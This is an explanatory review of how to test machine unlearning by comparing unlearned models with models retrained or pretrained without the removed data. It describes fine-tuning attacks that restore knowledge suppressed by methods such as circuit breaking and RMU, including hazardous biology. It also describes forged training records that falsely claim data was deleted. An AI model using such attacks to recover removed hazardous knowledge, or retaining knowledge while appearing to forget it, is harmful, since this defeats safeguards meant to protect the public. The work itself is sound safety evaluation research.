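A test on held-out items works poorly for skills and behavioural tendencies, because training on some examples teaches the model about the others. The same is true of photographs, since a network trained on some pictures of aeroplanes gets better at recognising others. The experimenter therefore has to measure how much the attack teaches. The most direct way is to train a second model from scratch by the original procedure, leaving out the forget set, and then attack it and the unlearned model in the same way. The retrained model has nothing from the forget set to recover, so its gains show how much the attack can teach.

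### A standard from privacy research

Exact unlearning produces a model like one trained from scratch without the forget set. The idea goes back to *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, in which Cao and Yang (2015) proposed that systems should be able to forget a person's data and everything derived from it. Their motives included privacy and security, since an attacker can slip misleading examples into a malware detector's training data. They also describe a colleague whose friend borrowed his laptop and searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The colleague's phone kept showing him news about the show even after he deleted the search.

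Cao and Yang judged unlearning by its completeness, the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system gives the same prediction as one retrained without the data. A wrong prediction doesn't count against the unlearned system if the retrained one makes the same mistake. The retrained system may still get many of the answers right, and the unlearned system is meant to match those too.

With simple learning algorithms, developers can sometimes get the same model that retraining without the data would produce, without actually retraining. Some malware detectors use their training data only to compute counts, such as how many malicious programs contain a certain feature. To forget one program, the developer subtracts it from the counts and recalculates, which gives exactly the same detector as retraining without it. For one such detector, this took about a second, while retraining took more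 than a day.

The influence of particular data is harder to subtract from a neural network, because each training step depends on all the steps before it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) so instead reduces the computation needed for retraining, with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. When someone withdraws their data, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from a copy saved just before that data was added.

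On two simple tasks, SISA with 20 parts made unlearning 4.6 and 2.5 times as fast as full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.4 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 19 points, although starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about two. SISA also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help with existing models.

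### From deletion to attacks

The privacy standard compares the two models as the developer delivers them. In an attack, what matters is how they compare after further training, and the unlearned model may look like the retrained one beforehand while still holding the forgotten data in its weights. (The same problem arises when a developer trains a model to imitate a retrained one.)

Suppose the experimenter fine-tunes both models on the same text, in the same order, with the same settings. Both have the same chance to learn from the text, to practise the test format and to pick up shortcuts. If the unlearned model then does better on the held-out part of the forget set, these benefits don't explain its lead. Apart from the unlearning procedure itself, the models' histories differ only in the forget set, so surviving knowledge is the natural explanation. The amount is

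excess = Acc(attacked unlearned model) − Acc(attacked retrained model)

where Acc is accuracy on the held-out items. If the unlearned model reaches 58% and the retrained one 50%, only the excess of eight points counts as recovery.

The retrained model's score after the attack can also serve as the baseline b in the corrected recovery rate. This baseline needs no separate correction for guessing, because it already includes the retrained model's correct guesses.

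The test items must still be held out of the attack text. If the text contains the test answers and the training lasts long enough, both models will memorise them and score close to 100%. The excess will then be close to zero even if the unlearned model had kept all the hazardous knowledge.

The two models should also have similar scores before the attack. If an unlearning method does nothing, its model scores far above the retrained one because it never stopped showing the knowledge. Its score also rises little during the attack, so the method would seem robust if we measured only that rise. Ataee and Triantafillou found that models that unlearning had barely changed also barely responded to a relearning attack, since they had little to regain.

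Finally, the calculation assumes that both models are equally good at learning from the attack text. Unlearning can break this assumption.

### Image classifiers that remember unusual aeroplanes

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on image classifiers, where the forget set is an exact list of images. Their main model was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, so retraining was practical.

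The forget set was 500 photographs, taken either from the aeroplane class or from all ten classes. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model for ten passes through the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten photographs, then tested it on the rest of the forget set. They did the same with the model retrained without the forget set. They judged unlearning good if the unlearned model's accuracy ended up no higher than the retrained model's.

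The forgotten photographs were of unusual aeroplanes, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. The retrained model classified just under 50% of them correctly. Several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level, which looks like success by the privacy standard. The models were then fine-tuned on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten photographs. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% after circuit breaking, random relabelling, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set, and SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. The retrained model stayed just under 50%, so the excess was about 50 points.

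The choice of reference point matters even for this striking result. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, and using that as the reference point would put the surviving memory at nearly 90 points. About 40 of those points come from what any network learns from other aeroplanes.

When the attack included 10 or 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes, the retrained model improved slightly on the others, evidently because unusual aeroplanes have something in common that it learned from the attack. It showed no such improvement when the forgotten photographs came from all ten classes. Comparing the two models accounts for this new learning, so nobody has to prove that the photographs are independent.

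The results also held on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on ResNet-34, a network about twice the size. But the ranking of the unlearning methods changed somewhat on the larger network, perhaps because Siddiqui and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the smaller one.

#### Why typical photographs show nothing

The retrained model recognises practically all typical aeroplanes before any attack, because the aeroplanes in the retain set look much the same. After the attack, every unlearned model recognises them too. The excess can never be larger than 100% minus the retrained model's score, so it is about zero whether or not any memory of the individual photographs survived. A random selection of aeroplanes gives almost the same result, since most of them are typical.

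Random relabelling made the model fail on typical aeroplanes. This moved it much further from the model retrained without the forget set, although accuracy alone would suggest thorough forgetting. When fine-tuning made the model recognise those aeroplanes again, it restored an ability that a model would have without ever seeing the forget set.

Questions about hazardous subjects vary in how useful they are for testing unlearning. A model can answer some of them from general biology, so its answers to those are little evidence of whether unlearning removed anything. The useful questions are those that the original model gets right and the model retrained without the hazardous data gets wrong, even after the attack.

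#### Which photographs bring the memory back

Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with photographs the model had not trained on. For a model unlearned with SCRUB, these restored less of the forgotten material, especially when the attack included few or no forgotten photographs. Hinton and Plaut's explanation for their networks may apply here, since training on new photographs is less likely to pull the weights back towards their earlier values than training on old ones. The retain set doesn't contain the forgotten photographs, but training on it may recover more of what the model learned from them.

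#### Distance from the original weights

To find out why some methods were more robust, Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved the weights:

distance = √[(θ₁ − θ′₁)² + (θ₂ − θ′₂)² + …]

Unlearning with SCRUB, circuit breaking or random relabelling moved the weights only a little from their original values, and those models recovered the unlearned knowledge almost completely. Methods that also shrink the weights moved them further, and those models resisted recovery better.

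For a second measurement, the experimenters mixed the original weights with the new ones in varying proportions and tested each mixture. Accuracy stayed high for all mixtures of the original and SCRUB models. It collapsed between the original and retrained models, even though both had started from the same random weights. This suggests that SCRUB had stayed close to the original solution, while retraining had found a different one. Distance predicted resistance better than this second measurement did.

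They then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original model. Both resisted the attack much better than the older methods. TAR, which others had designed to make language models resist fine-tuning, added no resistance in these experiments. The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

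The distance a model's weights have moved can't measure how much knowledge is gone. In many networks, doubling the weights that feed into a layer and halving those that lead out of it moves the weights a long way without changing any output. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that distance is not enough to predict how language models respond to relearning, and they propose a measure that accounts for how the forget set relates to the retain set. Comparison with the retrained model is a better test of an unlearning method than the distance the weights have moved.

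### Retrained language models for invented authors

Retraining a language model is practical if the knowledge comes from a short final stage of training. In TOFU, the developer teaches the model about the invented authors by fine-tuning, so repeating only the fine-tuning with some authors left out gives the same model as full retraining without them. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods on TOFU and other benchmarks, also provides many trained models for others to use.

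The never-trained control that Chen and colleagues attacked was a retrained model of this kind. Their results for models with three billion weights, described earlier, give these values for the excess, in extraction strength:

| Unlearning method | Attack with retain text | Attack with retain and forget text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | −0.006 | 0.735 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.369 | 0.506 |

The RMU results show that finding no excess with a single attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The second comparison works only because the training was too short for the retrained model to learn the answers in the attack text. It would be safer to fine-tune both models on some of the forgotten authors and test them on the others.

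As Deeb and Roger's made-up birthdays suggest, a small excess on TOFU is no guarantee of a small excess on facts from pretraining.

TOFU's retrained models also show how a language model answers when it doesn't know something. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked models which book by an invented author most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model named the right book. The retrained model made up a plausible title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, while a model ruined by unlearning only repeated the word "keen".

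They also measured the probability that the retrained model assigned to each correct answer. These probabilities varied widely, because the retained authors make some answers easier to predict than others. Forcing them all as low as possible would make a model less like the retrained one, much as random relabelling did with typical aeroplanes.

### Relearning more slowly than the retrained model

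An unlearned model can also do worse than the retrained one. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found this with generators, which are models that produce new images. They removed the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits trained on the MNIST dataset, and male faces from a generator of portraits trained on CelebA, using several unlearning methods for each. They then fine-tuned every unlearned generator, and a retrained one, for 50 steps on 20 images of the forgotten kind. If p is the share of new images that a classifier assigns to the forgotten kind, their measure is

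attack ratio = |change in p, unlearned generator| / |change in p, retrained generator|

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned generator brought the forgotten kind back more than the retrained one did. The ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53 for all four methods tested on faces, and between 0 and 0.32 for all six tested on digits.

Each ratio comes from a single attack and 128 generated images. The published ratios fit whole numbers of images if 70 of the retrained generator's 128 faces and 111 of its 128 digits changed. On that reading, 93 to 107 of each unlearned generator's 128 faces changed, which is 18 to 29 percentage points more than for the retrained generator. The standard error of such a difference is about six points at this sample size, so chance variation in the generated images probably doesn't explain it. A second attack or a second retrained generator might still have given a rather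 different figure.

Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the forgotten faces were still latent in the weights. They take the digit results as a sign that unlearning had succeeded, but a ratio below 1 doesn't support that. The retrained generator never saw the digit 1, so its weights contain nothing from the forgotten images, and no unlearned generator can contain less. If an unlearned generator does worse than the retrained one after the same fine-tuning, the cause must be something other than having less knowledge to recover, such as being worse at learning from the 20 images.

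This can happen when unlearning ruins the model. Gradient ascent, the most extreme case, had a ratio of zero, but it had also ruined the generator. The images no longer resembled digits, and fine-tuning didn't fix that. The UNO generators, with ratios of 0.27 and 0.29, still drew good digits, so general collapse doesn't explain their result. Unlearning may have moved them so far from producing the digit 1 that 50 steps of fine-tuning were not enough to bring it back.

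Slow relearning also doesn't show that no knowledge survived unlearning. Suppose an unlearned model gains 15 points from recovered knowledge but learns 25 points less from the attack text than the retrained model does. Its excess over the retrained model is −10 points. A model that recovers nothing and learns 10 points less has the same excess, so their scores after the attack don't show which one recovered knowledge.

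Developers can make a model relearn slowly on purpose. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends a model's weights with random ones, which makes them more like an untrained network's weights and slows further training. This is useful if it makes an attack harder, but developers should describe it as resistance to relearning, not as more thorough removal than retraining without the data.

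### Cost and chance

The obvious objection to retraining is that unlearning is meant to avoid that expense. Lu and colleagues cite a cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Mandal and Gottwald had no retrained reference for their largest generator, with 675 million weights, because training one from scratch was too expensive.

However, one retrained model can serve as the reference for many unlearned models. In each of their main settings, Siddiqui and colleagues trained 21 unlearned models, most of which took about two and a half hours each, so the three hours for a retrained model added little. Comparing small models with such a reference can expose a method that only hides knowledge before anyone applies the method to a large model. Passing the test is less conclusive, because a method that passes on a small classifier may fail on a large language model. Language models whose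 developers filtered the training data from the start offer a comparison at a larger scale.

Retraining is also a difficult reference point because training is partly random, so two models retrained on the same data will differ. Cao and Yang accepted unlearning as complete if the result was consistent with any one of the possible retrained systems. Bourtoule and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring unlearning to produce the same distribution of models as retraining.

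For an attack, the practical answer is to retrain several times and look at the spread. Suppose five retrained models score 44%, 47%, 50%, 53% and 56% after the attack. Their average is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. An unlearned model with 58% is eight points above the average but only two above the best of the five. If unlearned models vary as much, the standard error of the comparison is

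4.7 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 5.2 points

so an excess of eight points could easily be luck. An excess of 50 points, as with the unusual aeroplanes, could not be. Repeating the unlearning as well would narrow the uncertainty further. Cao and Yang's rule would be too lenient here, because the more often someone retrains, the more likely it is that one of the models happens to do as well as the unlearned one.

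### Topics without clear edges

Siddiqui and colleagues chose to unlearn individual photographs partly because a topic has no clear boundary. If the target is knowledge useful for making biological weapons, it is hard to say where permissible biology ends, so "the model trained without the data" could mean any of several models.

The choice of what to leave out of the retraining data can greatly change the measured excess. Suppose an unlearned model scores 57% after an attack. A model retrained without only the forget-set papers learns much of the same material from textbooks and review articles, and scores 55% after the attack. A model retrained without anything resembling virology scores 40%. The unlearned model's excess is 2 points over the first retrained model and 17 points over the second.

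Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first suggests that the unlearned model has kept little that came only from those papers, which might satisfy a publisher who wants them deleted. The second suggests that it has kept a good deal of virology, which is what matters for safety. However, a reference model that has read no virology may also be worse at learning from the attack text, so some of the 17 points could reflect that weakness rather than recovered knowledge. Experimenters can't remove this ambiguity, but they can state exactly what they left out and, where resources allow, try more than one boundary for what to exclude.

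### The same weights with and without the data

A more fundamental objection is that a model's weights can't show what it was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares a model to a Lego castle built with bricks from many friends. If one friend asks for a brick back, the builder could hand over another friend's identical, unused brick, leave the castle as it is, and say that the first friend's brick was never in it.

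Something similar works in training because each step uses only an average over a batch of examples:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

Two different batches with the same average gradient lead to the same new weights. A dishonest developer can therefore alter the record of a training run. For each step that used the example to be forgotten, the developer searches for another batch that leaves the example out but gives nearly the same result, and writes that batch into the record instead. The record then describes a training run without the example, even though the weights haven't changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

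They tested forging on a small network for handwritten digits by drawing many random batches and keeping the one whose training step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step missed the original by about a millionth. Large batches make forging easier because the average over many images varies little between batches. They conclude that no property of the finished weights can define unlearning. A developer can only show that it followed a suitable procedure, and an outsider must be able to check that it did.

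Later work questions how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) argues that the known attacks leave errors that an auditor can easily detect by repeating the recorded steps. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove for several kinds of model that only a tiny share of possible data points could stand in for a given one. For linear regression, that share shrinks at least in proportion to the error the auditor allows. Ordinary data would almost never contain such a point, so a forger would need unusual data, which an auditor might notice. These results make a false record easier to catch, but neither makes the finished weights sufficient evidence of what a model trained on.

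The objection is weaker against an attack experiment, because the experimenter trains the retrained model on known data, with the batches in random order. A forger picks each batch to imitate a step that used the forgotten example. If that example had been different, the forger would have picked different batches and arrived at different weights. Under the counterfactual definition, the forger's weights therefore still contain information about the example, even though none of the recorded batches include it.

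Comparing the model with one retrained without the data would also expose a forged claim of removal, if the data had affected the model enough to matter. Suppose a developer forges the training record to exclude 500 unusual aeroplanes and releases the original classifier unchanged. It will still recognise nearly all of them, while a classifier actually retrained without them recognises fewer than half. Testing both classifiers on those aeroplanes is enough to show the difference, without any attack.

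An outsider who has only one set of weights and the developer's word can't produce the retrained model without the training data, and has to rely on some check of the procedure, as Thudi and colleagues recommend. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic way for a developer to prove that it carried out the unlearning procedure without revealing the underlying data, with defences against two known methods of forging. If the procedure was an approximate one, such as RMU, the proof would not show whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

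## Why matching the retrained model's answers is not enough

Attacking a retrained model takes more work than comparing its answers with the unlearned model's, and many evaluations stop at the comparison. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds this into its definition of success. It takes a set of test inputs and computes

distance = average of ‖unlearned model's prediction − retrained model's prediction‖²

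Unlearning counts as successful if the distance between the two models' predictions is below some small number. The formula doesn't depend on how either model arrives at its predictions, so a model that retains the hazardous knowledge but doesn't output it can pass as easily as one that lacks the knowledge.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves that a model can match a retrained one's predictions on a whole dataset while its internal activations still differ, even in ways a simple linear classifier could detect. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove that for ordinary networks trained by gradient descent, no test of the outputs can show that the data are gone. They instead compare the internal layers with those of retrained models.

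A proof that such models can exist does not show that unlearning would ever produce one. For that we need an experiment.

### Two students of the same oracle

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model to imitate a retrained one directly, which gives as close a match as any unlearning method could be expected to achieve. They used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

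In the language experiment, the knowledge to remove was Korean. The original model had 100 million weights and trained on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The teacher, which Lee and colleagues call the oracle, had the same architecture but trained only on English. Two students then learned to imitate the teacher, one starting from the original model and the other from random weights.

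| Model | Starting weights | Training | Relearning of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | English text | Slow |
| Converted student | The original model's | Imitating the oracle on English and Korean text | Fast |
| Fresh student | Random | Imitating the oracle on English and Korean text | Slow, close to the oracle's pace |

Both students ended with a KL divergence close to zero. Because the distillation text included Korean, they had learned to respond to Korean much like a model that had never been trained on it.

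Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean text the original model was trained on. They tried ten learning rates and at each point kept the result that was best for an attacker. The converted student relearned Korean much faster than the other two models at every learning rate.

The second experiment gave the same pattern with larger models, which had about 300 million weights. The goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The original model got 87% of the multiplication and division problems right. The attack again lasted 500 steps and used about two million tokens of arithmetic and ordinary English.

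This attack was also effective at teaching arithmetic from scratch. The online post *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that even the oracle, which had never learned the arithmetic, reached 50% on it. The problems used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, so there were just 400 possible multiplications, and the attack text probably contained most of them. Therefore, only the converted student's lead over the oracle needs another explanation.

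The two students matched the oracle closely but not perfectly on text like their training text, and their outputs might have differed more on some unusual prompt. Korean also made up half of the original model's training data, whereas hazardous biology is a small part of an ordinary model's, so it may leave a fainter trace. Neither point affects the main result that two models with almost the same outputs can respond very differently to the same attack.

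### Distillation as a way to unlearn

The fresh student relearned slowly, which suggested a method that doesn't require training an oracle. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the unlearned model into a student with random weights. The student learns to match the unlearned model's outputs and, ideally, acquires none of the hidden knowledge still in that model's weights.

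Lee and colleagues tested distillation with three unlearning methods. The distilled models relearned more slowly than the unlearned ones, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division right and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had dropped from 87.5% to 62%. Maximum entropy unlearning trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. A teacher unlearned this way scored 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction.

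Distilling from random weights costs about as much as training a new model, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). It damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

A larger α destroys more of the old model, and β sets the size of the noise. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged one until it regains 95% of its performance on the retained material.

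Lee and colleagues score robustness on a scale where ordinary unlearning gets 0% and the oracle gets 100%. For example, if an ordinary unlearned model returns to 80% accuracy under attack, the oracle reaches 50% and an UNDO model reaches 65%, the UNDO model's robustness is 50%. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train one, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

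Weaker settings were less worthwhile, since about 30% of the computation gave only 50% robustness. Fabien Roger, who designed the held-out test with Deeb, called the UNDO results underwhelming in the discussion below the post. Roger wrote that one might have hoped for nearly perfect robustness with 1% of the computation. Roger also doubted that needing only a few labels was a real advantage over data filtering, because a developer could use the same labels to train a classifier to filter the rest of the data.

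UNDO did less well when Lee and colleagues applied it to a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B, after unlearning the WMDP material. It made the model harder to attack, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. When they damaged the model more (α = 0.6), it never recovered and scored 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. They attribute these results to too little training, since they could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google had used to pretrain the model.

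Distillation also failed outright in a preliminary experiment, in which the researchers made a small story-writing model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it. An attacker could still easily restore the ability in the student, so the teacher's outputs must have carried some information about trees. One of the researchers describes how such a leak can happen. Suppose a company has two data centres and the location of one is secret. A model that knows both locations will give the secret one some probability even when it completes a permitted sentence about the other. A student that imitates those probabilities learns the secret, although the teacher's most likely answer never reveals it.

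Knowledge can show up in a model's full output probabilities without showing up in its test scores, and the weights can hold information that the probabilities don't reveal.

### The wrapper account

Before these experiments, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a small "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them.

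In one test, the researchers trained a small model to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The easiest solution was to keep counting a's and add one. After fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers when asked for the number of a's, as if it had lost the skill. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it got better at counting a's again and worse at the new task. They could also still read the number of a's from its activations with a linear classifier.

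Restoring the skill by deleting a few neurons is better evidence than fast relearning that the skill had survived, because deleting neurons is very unlikely to teach a model to count. But the deletion worked this well only after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, and a higher rate sometimes damaged the original skill.

Jain and colleagues also used what they call reverse fine-tuning, which trains the models back towards the original task of counting *a*. Models that had practised counting *b* often enough during pretraining counted *a* well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely practised it took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count *b* but never *a* needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher learning rate.

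They then repeated the test on small models that write children's stories, training them to stop writing plot twists. The control had never been trained on a story with a twist. With one of the three fine-tuning methods, the models began reverse fine-tuning with the same share of twist stories as the control. The table shows how that share changed as reverse fine-tuning went on.

| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
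|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained to avoid twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so a comparison made only at the end of the attack would have found no difference. The early lead is also less certain than it looks. All but one of the percentages that Jain and colleagues report for this test fit a count out of 16 stories, and if that was the count, the gap between 44% and 31% is two stories. The loss is firmer evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

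### Facts, or features that make facts easy to learn

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the two students differed only in their starting weights, so the original model's weights must have carried something that survived distillation, did not show in the outputs and sped up relearning. It could have been something other than the knowledge that the oracle lacked. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's behaviour while leaving its underlying capabilities intact. That may be right, but it goes further than their experiment shows.

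A model trained to predict Korean text has to learn how characters form words and how particles mark the subject of a sentence, and it also learns facts, such as when a certain king died. A converted student that had kept the grammar but lost every fact would still relearn Korean faster than the oracle. It would relearn the facts faster too, because it could already parse the sentences that state them. Under the counterfactual definition, this speed is not evidence that the facts survived, because the grammar would be the same whichever year the king had died in and so contains no information about the year. Similarly, a student that could still recognise a multiplication problem and pick out the two numbers would learn multiplication faster than the oracle, even if it had retained none of the products.

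This distinction matters more for hazardous facts than for a skill such as knowing Korean, where grammar is a large part of the skill. An attacker who recovers only features still has to find text that states the facts.

The researchers' explanations leave both possibilities open. The post refers to "path-dependent inductive biases", meaning that how a model reached its present outputs affects what it learns easily next. In a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee writes that the structure supporting the capability never left the weights, so training only has to reconnect it. Lee acknowledges having no formal argument that this must be so. Lee also suggests that robust unlearning always requires heavy damage to a model. Xiao and colleagues' results are some evidence against that, since their models resisted an attack with related facts and lost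 little general ability. However, that attack was weaker than one using eight million tokens of the target material.

The speed might even have nothing to do with Korean. The converted student had been through two rounds of training and the fresh student only one, which could by itself affect how fast they learn. To test this, an experimenter could pretrain a third student on English and Finnish, convert it to imitate the same oracle, and then attack it with Korean. If it learned Korean as fast as the converted student did, the converted student's earlier exposure to Korean would not explain its speed.

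Another approach is to locate the layers that hold the advantage. *Lost but not erased* (2026) did this with speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. The experimenters swapped blocks of layers between these models and models of the second language, let the joins adapt for 2,000 steps, and measured how quickly each hybrid relearned the first language. If the advantage moves with the layers that process sounds, features are the more likely explanation. But location alone can't prove this, because a layer may hold both.

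To separate facts from features, the experimenter needs two models with the same features but different facts. Suppose two original models train on identical Korean text, except for the birth years of a few hundred invented people, which are chosen at random for each model. Both models then learn to imitate an oracle that has never seen these people. Finally, both are fine-tuned on the same Korean text, which gives none of the tested birth years. Knowing the grammar should help both equally. If each then favours the years from its own pretraining, the facts were still in the weights. If both relearn Korean quickly but do no better than chance on the years, the features probably survived and the facts did not, although the fine-tuning may also have failed to bring the facts back. Revealing some of the birth years and testing on the others, as Deeb and Roger did, would make that failure less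 likely.

No unlearning experiment described so far has done exactly this, but Xiao and colleagues come close to part of it. They saved each model after every pass of unlearning and attacked every saved version, so they could compare versions that had almost the same accuracy on the target questions before the attack. On both datasets they compared, versions made with MCU regained less accuracy on the held-out facts than versions made without it. Good features for biology could not have supplied those facts, so the versions without MCU must have kept more of them in a form the attack could reach. However, the versions matched only in accuracy, and their full output probabilities may already have differed before the attack.

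## Filtered models as never-trained controls for hazardous knowledge

Experimenters studying hazardous biology in a large language model usually can't invent the facts, as they can with birth years, or train the model twice, with and without the data, as they can with a small model. The nearest substitute for a model retrained without the data is one whose developer filtered the training data from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models for *Deep Ignorance*, along with an unfiltered model for comparison, and released them for others to use.

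### Two kinds of model under two attacks

The models have 6.9 billion weights each and share one architecture. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more science and question answering. The filtered models trained twice on a small part of the text left after filtering, to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. Each run took about five days on 128 processors. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to a copy of the unfiltered model. The resulting model had trained on the hazardous material but no longer showed much knowledge of it.

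O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the 24,453 biology papers in Li and colleagues' forget set. They did this four times per model, twice by training all the weights and twice with low-rank adapters, and averaged the results. The longest attacks made two passes through the papers, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Some of the WMDP-Bio questions came from these papers, so the attack could teach a model the answers. O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the attack with the same settings on WikiText, which contains little of the relevant biology.

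| Model | Biology score after training on the papers | Biology score after training on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | Rose quickly | Rose quickly |
| Filtered | Rose slowly, over thousands of steps | Did not change |

The WikiText results are the clearest evidence of recovery. The circuit-broken model regained its biology knowledge after training on text that could hardly have taught it, while the filtered models gained nothing from the same text. If WikiText had contained the answers, or if more training had made models better at the test, the filtered models should have improved too. The training is also unlikely to have worked by repairing general damage, because circuit breaking had barely lowered the model's scores on other subjects.

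Both kinds of model had the same opportunity to learn from the biology papers. The circuit-broken model's early lead is therefore evidence of recovery, and the filtered models' slow rise shows roughly how much the papers teach. The comparison is most useful early in the attack, before the filtered models catch up. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering resisted the attack more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Even so, someone who already has the papers can teach a model new knowledge cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full attack costs about $50 in computing.

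Circuit breaking might itself make a model learn biology faster, which would look like recovery. O'Brien and colleagues' results make this unlikely. When they also applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, those models resisted fine-tuning about as well as models with filtering alone, and perhaps slightly better. The circuit-broken models with and without filtering went through the same procedure but differ in their training data, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a circuit-broken model with one that was only filtered.

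The filtered models could evidently read text like the papers, which makes it less likely that poor comprehension slowed their learning. To test whether models could use hazardous information in a prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. However, using a passage in a prompt is different from storing its contents in the weights. The unfiltered model may still have had features, such as a better grasp of how virologists write, that helped it learn from the papers faster.

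### Why the filtered models do better than guessing

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strictly filtered model 34.7% and the less strictly filtered one 33.9%. Sampling error is about 1.5 points, so the filtered models' scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing. After correction for guessing, the filtered models seem able to answer about 12% of the questions, half as many as the unfiltered model.

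The result was different when the prompt did not include the answer options. In that test, the experimenters calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. They left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, while the two filtered models scored 24.4% and 26.8%, both within sampling error of the 25% expected from guessing.

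One possible reason for the 34% is that the filtered models learned from hazardous documents that the filter had missed. The keyword blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test. But the test used only scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not measure how many relevant web pages the blocklist had missed.

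In the last stage of training, the strict filter removed almost twice as many documents as the milder one, but the two filtered models' scores differed by no more than chance would explain. This is indirect evidence that the documents the milder filter let back in do not account for much of the score. Both filters used the same blocklist, though, so both would have missed documents that contained too few of its terms.

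The models may also have worked out some answers from biology that the filter allowed. A model that could rule out one wrong option on every question, then guess among the other three, would score 33%, and general biology might often be enough to rule one out.

Maiwald and colleagues show that fine-tuning on permitted data can improve a filtered model's predictions about proteins excluded from its training data. They trained protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, on data without viral proteins or their close relatives. They then fine-tuned the largest model, which has three billion weights, on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. The average rank correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the measured effects of mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's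 original score.

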